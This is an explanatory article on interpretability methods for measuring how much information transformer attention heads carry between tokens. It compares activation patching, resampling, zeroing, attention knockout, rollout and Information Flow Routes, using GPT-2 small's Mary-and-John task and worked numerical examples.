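# Measuring how much information each attention head carries between tokens by resampling inputs

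## Attention heads, token positions and patching: the background

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most of its computation runs separately at each position in the sequence. Only components called attention heads copy information from one position to another. When a model ends a sentence with a name that last appeared ten words earlier, one or more attention heads must have brought that name forward.

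Researchers estimate how much information an attention head moves between tokens by replacing what the head reads with what it would have read on a different text, and measuring the change in the model's output. Knowing what information each head carries lets them trace an answer back to the words behind it and test whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is true or merely plausible. It also gives them some control over that behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work that suppressed toxic output by intervening on selected heads.

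### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Most readers would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a task out of sentences like this one and studied how GPT-2 small solves it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by present standards. The task is still in use because it is easy to work with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes that the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring simple, and that an experimenter can vary the names, places and objects one at a time.

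GPT-2's tokenizer splits the sentence into 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. A word's token includes the space before it, so the tokens for the two names are " Mary" and " John". The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, shows the split for a nearly identical sentence. A token's position is its place in the sequence. " Mary" is at position 2, " John" is at positions 4 and 10, and the last " to" is at position 14. The model predicts the next word at position 14.

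At each position the model keeps one running vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Researchers call it the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for the position number. Each layer then adds to it twice. Writing $x(t)$ for the running vector at position $t$ and $o_h(t)$ for the output of head $h$ there:

$$x(t) \leftarrow x(t) + \sum_h o_h(t), \qquad \text{then} \qquad x(t) \leftarrow x(t) + \mathrm{MLP}(x(t))$$

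*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies $x(14)$ by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

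The second addition comes from the MLP, or multilayer perceptron. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), this is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x(t)) = W_{\text{out}}\, g\big(W_{\text{in}}\, x(t)\big)$$

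The only running vector on the right-hand side is the one at $t$. The model applies the same two matrices separately at every position, so changing $x(2)$ just before an MLP does not change that MLP's output at position 14. Layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each component reads from the residual stream, also uses only the entries of one position's vector. Attention heads are therefore the only components that move information between positions. Without them, GPT-2 would have to predict the word after "gave a book to" from the final " to" and its position number alone.

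The MLPs still matter. As Arora (2022) points out in *Some intuitions about transformers*, they can work on the information attention has already moved to their position. When Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP after the first layer, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task.

### What one head computes

A head has four weight matrices. It uses three of them to compute a query, a key and a value at every position:

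$$q(t) = W_Q\,x(t), \qquad k(s) = W_K\,x(s), \qquad v(s) = W_V\,x(s)$$

Here $t$ is the destination, the position the head writes to, and $s$ is the source, the position it reads from. (Strictly, $x$ in these formulas is the running vector after layer normalisation.) The query at the destination and the key at the source together give a score, and a softmax over the sources turns the scores into attention weights:

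$$\mathrm{score}(t,s) = \frac{q(t)\cdot k(s)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A(t,s) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{score}(t,s)}}{\sum_{s' \le t} e^{\mathrm{score}(t,s')}}$$

The number $d$ is the length of the query vector, 64 in GPT-2 small. For any one destination the weights are positive and sum to 1. The whole table of weights, for all destinations and sources on one input, is the head's attention pattern. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and its fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so $W_O$ can go inside:

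$$o(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A(t,s)\, W_O\, v(s) = \sum_{s \le t} c(t,s)$$

Each term $c(t,s)$ is the contribution of the head's connection from source $s$ to destination $t$. At position 14, the end of the sentence, the head's output is exactly $c(14,1) + c(14,2) + \dots + c(14,14)$. The term $c(14,2)$ is the part of that output that comes from the value at " Mary".

Elhage and colleagues emphasise that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine the weight $A(t,s)$, and the value determines the vector that the weight multiplies.

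The terms add up exactly, but they do not vary independently. In an invented example, a head at position 14 has a score of 2 for " Mary", 0 for each " John", and scores low enough to ignore everywhere else. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the score of the first " John" rises to 2, the weight on " Mary" falls to 0.47, although nothing at position 2 has changed. Any change to one key that alters its score also shifts the weights on all the other sources for that destination.

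Attention weights alone don't measure what each connection carries, because each weight multiplies a vector. A weight of 0.9 may multiply a vector that is close to zero, or one that is the same on every text, and in either case the connection delivers little or nothing specific to the source. Kadem and Zheng recount how experiments led the field to this view. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could give identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted tokens often made little difference. Researchers then moved from looking at attention patterns to intervening on heads.

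### The causal mask

The sums above run only over sources with $s \le t$. This restriction is called the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position, and if a head could read from later positions, it could copy the answer. To prevent this, the model in effect sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

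Information therefore moves only from left to right. The running vector at position 2 cannot contain information about the second " John" at position 10. The information GPT-2 uses to choose between the names has to reach position 14 before the last layer ends, either directly or through positions in between.

Even so, there are many possible routes. On 14 tokens, a head has 91 connections from an earlier position to a later one, plus 14 from a position to itself. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, that makes 13,104 connections between different positions for one short sentence. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the model's computation on their task to 26 heads. Among these, the Name Mover Heads attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59 and copy it to the final position. The S-Inhibition Heads also write at the final position, but read mainly from the second " John". Their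 output changes the Name Mover Heads' queries, which shifts attention from " John" to " Mary". A connection can therefore strongly affect the answer by changing where a later head reads, even if it doesn't carry the answer itself.

### A number to measure

Measuring any of this takes a metric, a single number that sums up the model's output. The usual choice for the Mary and John sentence is the logit difference:

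$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{" Mary"}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{" John"})$$

A positive value means that the model gives " Mary" a higher probability than " John". Exponentiating $m$ gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a model can rank " Mary" above " John" and still rank a third token above both.

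A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give further reasons for preferring the logit difference. It is unaffected by components that raise both names equally, for instance because a name fits the grammar. It is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed amount towards " Mary" gets roughly the same credit whatever the other components are doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can rise because " John" became less likely rather than because " Mary" became more likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

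### Patching

The final running vector is the sum of everything the components have added, so one could project a single term $c(14,2)$ onto the direction that separates " Mary" from " John" to measure its direct effect on the metric. This calculation misses the term's effects through later layers, where other heads and MLPs take the running vector as input. To include those effects, the experimenter has to change the activation (any intermediate vector or number in the network) and rerun the rest of the model.

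Activation patching does this with two texts. The original input is the one whose processing the experimenter wants to explain, and the donor input supplies the replacement. With "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" as the original, a possible donor is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to", for which the right answer is " John". The procedure is short:

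1. Run the model on the donor input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original input and record the metric.
3. Run it on the original input again, but overwrite one chosen activation with its saved donor value, and let the model recompute everything downstream.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3.

The effect of the patch is the change in the metric. If the metric falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the effect is −2. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, summarizes the experiment as two prompts and three forward passes.

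The architecture determines what is downstream of a patch. If the experimenter patches the output of one head in the tenth layer at position 14, the model recomputes the tenth layer's MLP at that position, then the eleventh and twelfth layers. All earlier layers, and the other heads in the tenth, keep their original values. A patch at position 10 can affect more positions, because heads in later layers can carry the change to positions 11 to 14, though not to positions 1 to 9.

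The first nine tokens of the two sentences are identical, so with the causal mask every activation at positions 1 to 9 is the same in both runs, and patching any of them has no effect. That includes the activations at " Mary", the position from which the Name Mover Heads copy the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues used donors with three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a book to", so the activations differ at all three name positions.

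An experimenter can also copy in the other direction, from the original run into the donor run, to see whether an activation is enough to restore the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give quite different results. They also note that guides to patching often call the two texts the "source" and "destination" prompts, which are unrelated to the source and destination positions of an attention head. Instead of activations from a donor run, an experimenter can use zeros, averages or several other replacements, which Li and Janson (2024) compare in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

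The patching procedure has changed little, and researchers now apply it to much newer models than GPT-2. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) applies it to GPT-2 small and to two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and shows that patching one component at a time can miss interactions between components.

Overwriting a head's whole output at position 14 replaces all fourteen terms of its sum at once, so the effect does not reveal which source mattered. To test the single connection from " Mary", the experimenter swaps one term and keeps the other thirteen:

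$$o(14) \;\to\; o(14) - c(14,2) + c'(14,2)$$

where $c'(14,2)$ is the replacement. It may combine the donor's value with the original attention weight, the donor's weight with the original value, or both from the donor. These are different interventions and can have different effects, so a claim about how much information the connection carries needs a definition that fixes which one it refers to.

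## What it means for a head to carry information

The claim that a head carries information from a source to a destination can mean four different things. It can mean that the head's attention weight on the source is high, or that the contribution $c(t,s)$ is a large part of what the head writes. It can mean that someone could work out a fact about the source from that contribution alone. Or it can mean that the model uses the information, so that its output would have been different if the source had held something else. Resampling measures information carried in this last sense. An invented example shows how much the four can differ.

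### A head with two sources

Suppose that a head reads from two sources, A and B, and that its values are single numbers instead of vectors. On every input it gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. The value at A is always 5. The value at B is +10 on the input in question, and on other inputs it is +10 or −10 equally often. The head's output is

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 5.5$$

If the metric is the output itself, removing A's term lowers it from 5.5 to 1.0, a drop of 4.5. Resampling A doesn't change the output, because every donor input also has a 5 there. When the experimenter resamples B, half of the donors also supply +10 and leave the output at 5.5. The other half supply −10, which lowers the output to 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5. The average drop from resampling B is 1.0.

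| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the output | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| What one could decode from the value | nothing (0 bits) | its sign (1 bit) |
| Average cost of resampling | 0 | 1.0 |

The most attended source carries no information. A's term works like a bias, a constant that the model adds whatever the text is. The model may still depend on it: if later layers expect an input of around 5, removing the term could do a lot of damage. Removal measures how much the model relies on the term being there at all, while resampling measures how much it relies on the term having this value and not the one it has on other texts. (Knockout, which forces A's weight to zero, would change the output in yet another way, because the softmax would hand A's share to B.)

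In real models, heads often give a high weight to a source that contributes very little. Many heads put much of their attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text, called an attention sink. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, measured how this affects explanations of GPT-2 small, using 50 sentences of the Mary and John type. When they divided the credit for a prediction according to attention weight alone, the sink received 29% of the positive credit on average and outranked every real word in 32% of the sentences. When they instead credited each source with what it added to the output, the sink's share fell to 19% and it never ranked first. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) describes similar sinks among the image tokens of vision-language models. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large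 Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no clear correlation in such models between a head's attention to the image and its importance.

### Decodable but unused

Source B in the example is both decodable and used. If the layers after the head did not use its output, anyone inspecting that output could still decode B's sign, but resampling B would not change the model's answer.

The usual test for decodable information is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why a probe can be accurate without having found anything the model uses. The probe may have detected a correlate of the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech, or later layers may never use the property. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

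Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with an existing truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false margin was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

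Some of that difference was bound to appear, since they had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. It also shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other. But the features from the probe's list alone shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones did, so the probe was relying mostly on features that had little effect on the model's answer.

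### The causal definition

To define use for a single connection, take a head $h$, an original input $u$, and donor inputs $u'$ that the experimenter draws from a donor distribution $D$. The effect of the connection from source $s$ to destination $t$ is

$$E_h(s \to t;\, u) = \mathbb{E}_{u' \sim D}\Big[\, m\big(u;\; r_h(s) \to r'_h(s) \text{ at } t\big) - m(u) \,\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the metric, $r_h(s)$ is the key and value the head computes at the source, and $r'_h(s)$ is the same pair computed on the donor input. The effect is the average change in the metric when we replace the source's key and value with the donor's, for this head and this destination only.

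A head computes one key and one value per source, and every later destination uses the same pair, so the experimenter swaps the pair only in the calculation for $t$. The model then recomputes the attention weights at $t$, the head's output there, and everything downstream. A negative effect means the connection was raising the metric. In the example, $E$ is 0 for A and −1.0 for B.

If the attention weights stay fixed and the metric is simply the head's output, the formula reduces to the average donor contribution minus the original one:

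$$E = \mathbb{E}\big[c'(t,s)\big] - c(t,s)$$

That is 4.5 − 4.5 for A and 0 − 1.0 for B. In a language model, neither condition holds in general, so the experimenter has to run the network.

The effect depends on the choice of $m$ and $D$. If the metric only records whether the head's output is positive, B's effect is zero, because 5.5 and 3.5 are both positive. The effect is also zero if every donor has +10 at B. Similarly, in the Mary and John sentences, a donor that changed only the second " John" left nothing to measure at " Mary". So the claim that a connection carries no information holds only for a particular metric and set of alternative texts.

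Signed changes can also cancel. On inputs where B is −10, resampling it raises the output by 1.0 on average, so the mean effect over all original inputs is zero, although B matters on every one of them. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives an extreme case in which the output is the exclusive-or of two independent coin tosses, which is 1 if exactly one is heads and 0 otherwise. Turning over one coin always changes the output, but the output still averages one half. Experimenters can avoid such cancellation by defining the metric relative to the right answer for each input, as the logit difference does, or by averaging the absolute sizes of the changes.

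### How this differs from mutual information

In information theory, the information that one variable $X$ carries about another, $Y$, usually means Shannon's mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It uses no metric and doesn't depend on the size of the values. If B's value were ±1,000 instead of ±10, an observer would still learn one bit from it, but the measured effect of resampling it would rise from 1.0 to 100.

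Mutual information also measures association, whatever its cause. Janzing and colleagues point out that a common cause can make $X$ and $Y$ informative about each other when neither influences the other. Conditioning on the remaining inputs $Z$ doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide a real influence. For example, suppose position 10 always repeats the name at position 4 in a set of sentences, and a head reads the name only from position 10. Once an observer knows the name at position 4, position 10 adds nothing, so the conditional mutual information is zero even though the head depends on position 10.

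Their solution is to cut the link from $X$ to $Y$ and feed the open end with an independent copy of $X$, drawn from the distribution that $X$ normally has. They illustrate it with a vaccine that works less well in old people, who are also keener to get it. Cutting the link means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The strength of the link is the divergence between the original behaviour and the behaviour after the cut:

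$$C_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x',z)\,P(x')}$$

When $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, this quantity equals $I(X;Y)$. When $Y$ has other causes $Z$, it is at least the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, with equality if $X$ is independent of $Z$. In the two-source example, it is 0 bits for A and 1 bit for B.

Janzing and colleagues suggest simulating the cut on real data by shuffling the observed values of $X$ among the samples, which is resampling with donors from the same distribution as the originals. The causal definition for heads uses the same cut but measures the change in a chosen metric, whereas theirs measures a divergence in bits.

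Neither quantity identifies where the information originated. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that measures of link strength do not distinguish what a variable generated itself from what it inherited from its causes. The distinction matters in a transformer because, after the first layer, the running vector at a position includes whatever earlier heads wrote there. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that by the middle layers of language models, these vectors had moved well away from the embeddings of their own tokens. An effect at the position of " John" may therefore reflect information about another word that an earlier head copied there. Attention plots do little to reveal this, since Abdelhalim and colleagues still got patterns that looked linguistically sensible after shuffling the token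 embeddings.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Several methods estimate what moves between tokens from a single run of the model, without replacing anything. Two early ones use only attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer and mix the result half and half with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream passing each position on to itself:

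$$\bar{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices layer by layer, treating each weight as the share of a token's identity that passes along a connection. A route with weights 0.8 and 0.5 therefore passes on 0.4. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow they allow, which is 0.5 for the same route. Both methods ignore the value vectors, so both would score A nine times as high as B.

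Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the effects with the attention scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.29 for the raw weights of the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The model had no causal mask, and they warned that in a model with one, both methods would be biased toward early tokens unless corrected.

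*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) shows that the bias is serious in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, uncorrected attention flow ranked the tokens in order of position, from earliest to latest. Methods that add up all the routes information can take mostly measure the number of routes, which is far larger for earlier tokens. In a 28-layer model, information can reach the answer position by 28 routes from the preceding token and by about $3 \times 10^{27}$ routes from a token 100 positions back.

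Scoring each token by its strongest route worked much better. The correlation with the effects of replacing tokens rose to between 0.52 and 0.68, while neither rollout nor flow exceeded 0.37. Attention weights can be good evidence of which tokens a model uses, at least when the task is to look something up. Most of the prompts were artificial look-up tasks, in which knowing only which tokens belonged to the relevant records was enough for a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. The method also averages over heads, so it can't assign an effect to any one of them.

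Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) give a theoretical defence of attention flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players. They proved that attention flow follows this rule for tokens in the same layer, and that raw weights and rollout cannot. But the payoff in the proof is the total flow, so dividing it fairly doesn't guarantee that flow tracks the model's answer. They acknowledge that this payoff doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct.

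### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, bring in the values. Their method treats the attention weights as constants and writes the vector $y$ at each point in the network as a sum of contributions $z_1 + z_2 + \dots$ It then scores each contribution by how close it comes to the total:

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

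The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A contribution's importance is its share of the total proximity. The method works backwards from the final vector, keeping every connection whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold.

The approach is fast and applies to any prediction. Ferrando and Voita analysed a batch of 50 Mary and John sentences in 5 seconds, while an automated patching search had taken 8 minutes. Most of the heads in their routes were ones that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Several others were not in the patching circuit but were active on nearly every sentence. These extra heads were about as active on contrasting sentences with three different names, so they dropped out when Ferrando and Voita looked only at the difference between the two sets. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026) has since applied the approach to models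 that generate music.

Ferrando and Voita also object that patching results depend on the choice of contrasting text. Their example is the "greater-than" task, in which a model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The earlier patching work used a contrasting text with 01 as the starting year. With that text, they found the same heads important in both versions, since choosing a year after 01 still takes a comparison. With 00, the heads that handle the comparison became less important.

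How much information a head carries depends on which texts are compared, and this dependence is part of the question being asked. A head that compares years does the same computation on two texts that both need the comparison, so it carries little information that distinguishes them. Leaving out the contrast doesn't solve the problem. For the two-source head, Information Flow Routes gives A a proximity of 5.5 − 1.0 = 4.5 and B a proximity of 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0, so A gets 82% of the importance even though it delivers a constant.

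### One linear graph

Information Flow Routes takes the attention weights as given, so it can trace what a head copies but cannot explain why the head attended where it did. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, acknowledges the same gap in its graphs. To close this gap, Chen and colleagues write attention heads and MLPs in one form, as a selection over a set of values. The selection is the attention weights in a head and the neuron activations in an MLP. Freezing every selection as it was when the model ran turns the network into a single linear graph, which can be used to trace the credit for a logit back to the input tokens.

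At a head, the credit first goes to the source positions, according to what each one added to the output. Each source's credit then splits into three equal parts, one each for the components that built the value, the key, and the query. Unlike the scores in Information Flow Routes, these scores can be negative and depend on which answer the experimenter asks about.

The graph agrees well with several independent tests. In Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues subtracted one component's output from the input to later attention layers or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between this increase in error and their scores averaged 0.72 to 0.96. On the Mary and John task, the graph ranked the S-Inhibition heads first among the inputs to the Name Mover Heads' queries, as Wang and colleagues had found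 by patching, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. When Chen and colleagues deleted input tokens in order of importance, however, the method did barely better than Information Flow Routes, scoring 0.085 against 0.084.

Subtracting a component removes it, and A passes the removal test with an effect of 4.5. Agreement with that test shows that the graph finds what the model relies on, including constants. Chen and colleagues encountered such constants when components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt. To find out why, they compared the Mary and John sentences with matched ones in which no name repeats. Between layers 2 and 6 of GPT-2 small, the components that patching had identified appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the repetition. The frequency for first-layer components hardly changed, as it would for a bias.

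Donor-free methods save a lot of computation and suit a first search for connections worth testing. But separating the constant contributions from the informative ones required a second text. Chen and colleagues had no suitable matched text for the greater-than task, so they could not separate the two there.

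## What to put in place of the original signal

Experimenters replace the original signal with donor activations, zeros, averages, or constants trained to do as little harm as possible, or they remove the connection. The choice matters even for the head with two sources, A (always 5, with a weight of 0.9) and B (+10 or −10, with a weight of 0.1). The table shows what its output of 5.5 becomes under each method when B is +10.

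| Replacement | What a change in output reveals | Output with A replaced | Output with B replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The model relies on the signal being there at all | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Knockout after the softmax | The same | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Knockout before the softmax | The head behaves differently when it has to read from its other sources | 10 | 5.0 |
| Mean | The model relies on the signal differing from its average | 5.5 | 4.5 |
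| Resampling | The model relies on this value and not one from another text | 5.5 | 5.5 or 3.5 |
| Optimal constant | The model does worse even with the best fixed substitute | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In the last row, harm is the squared change in output. Depending on the method, replacing A lowers the output by 4.5, raises it by 4.5 or does not change it. A is a constant and carries no information, so any nonzero effect must come from something else.

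### Zeroing

Zeroing needs no second text. It is suited to testing whether a model could do without a component, for example before deleting it to save computation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score the quality of answers, recommends zeroing when no contrasting pair of texts is available.

As a measure of information it has a basic flaw. Any activation $a(u)$ is the sum of its average over texts, $\mu$, and its deviation from that average:

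$$a(u) = \mu + \big(a(u) - \mu\big)$$

Zeroing the signal removes both its average and its deviation from that average, although only the deviation can distinguish one text from another. Wang and colleagues warn that later layers may rely on the average as a bias, and they found zeroing noisy in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main zeroing experiments with averages as a check.

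If this explanation is right, zeros and averages should give similar results where $\mu$ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern when it disabled selected units in several language models and measured the loss of accuracy on grammar tests. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were almost zero, the losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose average activations were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. These activations were averaged across units in all layers, so an individual unit's mean could still have been far from zero.

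The evidence for single heads is mixed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled, or "ablated", the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3% when averages did, a difference within the margin of error. But *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* found that the two methods had opposite effects in Gemma-2-2B. It looked for the head behind a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds when a word occurs for the second time. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drove the feature, but replacing the same head's output with its average raised the activity by 7%. This test covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

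Zeroing can also break a model. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed small groups of heads in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they zeroed heads that were active on a trivia task, its scores on three mathematics tests and one science test all fell to zero. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, so it is little evidence of what those heads carry. In a 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the trivia heads changed the scores by at most ten points, and two of the four rose.

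### Knockout and attention sinks

There are two ways to knock out a connection. The experimenter can let the softmax run and then set one weight to zero, which removes the contribution $c(t,s)$ and leaves the others alone. With A removed, the output is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, the same as for zeroing. Alternatively, the experimenter can set the score to minus infinity before the softmax, which is how the causal mask hides later positions. The remaining weights then grow until they sum to 1 again, and the output becomes

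$$o(t) \;\to\; \frac{o(t) - c(t,s)}{1 - A(t,s)}$$

With A masked, the numerator is 1.0 and the denominator is 0.1, so the output is 10. B now has all the attention, so it contributes ten times as much as before. Masking a source therefore removes its signal and amplifies all the others. The amplification grows with the weight of the masked source. Masking B, which has a weight of 0.1, multiplies A's contribution by only 1.11.

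Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced masking before the softmax under the name "attention knockout". They studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". At the last position, they stopped all heads in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) from reading the subject, "Beats Music". In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. They concluded that the last position first collects the relation ("is owned by") and then extracts the answer from the subject. Since they blocked every head in the window at once, the experiment doesn't measure how much any single head carries. Information copied from the subject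 to other words before the window could also still reach the last position.

Masking is still used, for example by Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Back to the Question* to find out how irrelevant images mislead Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text. With five irrelevant images present, blocking attention from the text to these images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the resulting failures and made only 5% of previously correct answers wrong. Blocking attention between images in the same layers corrected 10% of the failures and made 57% of previously correct answers wrong. General damage to a model rarely corrects its answers, so the improvement is good evidence that misleading information passed through the blocked text-to-image attention. Some of the improvement may still be due to amplification, because part of the freed attention would have gone to the relevant image.

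In most language models, much of the freed attention goes to a sink, usually the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the first token gets the highest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and similar models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the attention it receives adds almost nothing to the output.

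Suppose the two-source head also had a sink at the first token, with a weight of 0.6 and a value of zero, leaving 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. Masking A would multiply the other weights by only 1/0.7, or 1.43. The output would be 1.43, against 1.0 if the experimenter zeroed A's weight after the softmax, so the two forms of knockout would nearly agree. But masking the sink would multiply the contributions of A and B by 2.5 and raise the output from 2.5 to 6.25, so the sink would appear very important although it added nothing to the output.

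The problem arises because the softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained small models on a task in which a head should act only at a trigger token. With a softmax, the head put nearly all its attention on the first position at every other token. With a ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the model did about as well without this attention sink. In a ReLU head, blocking one source doesn't change the other weights, so the two forms of knockout give the same result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an intermediate case. Its softmax includes a learned score that belongs to no token, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that 34% to 48% of the attention goes to this score. When a mask frees weight in this model, some of that weight therefore goes to no token.

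### Knockout and resampling on a known circuit

In 2023, two researchers spent a week comparing knockout with resampling on GPT-2 small and the Mary and John sentence. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found gave them five connections to look for:

- **From " Mary" to the final " to".** Name Mover Heads copy the answer.
- **From the first " John" to " went".** A head copies the name to the next position.
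- **From " went" to the second " John".** Another head, called an induction head, uses that copy to recognise that the name has occurred before.
- **From the first " John" to the second.** Duplicate Token Heads detect the repetition directly.
- **From the second " John" to the final " to".** S-Inhibition Heads pass on which name to avoid.

For every pair of positions, they intervened on all heads at once and kept the ten connections with the largest effect on the logit difference. Zeroing the weights after the softmax recovered four of the five. The connection between the two " John" tokens had the right sign, but its effect was only 0.1.

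Zeroing also produced connections that the circuit doesn't explain: from "When" and " Mary" to " and", from " and" to both " John" tokens, and from " gave" to the final " to". The researchers suspected that most of these were signs of "hemorrhage", meaning that the intervention had damaged the model generally instead of removing a specific piece of information. Since " and" is the third token, it can receive information from only two earlier tokens, and every head had lost one of them.

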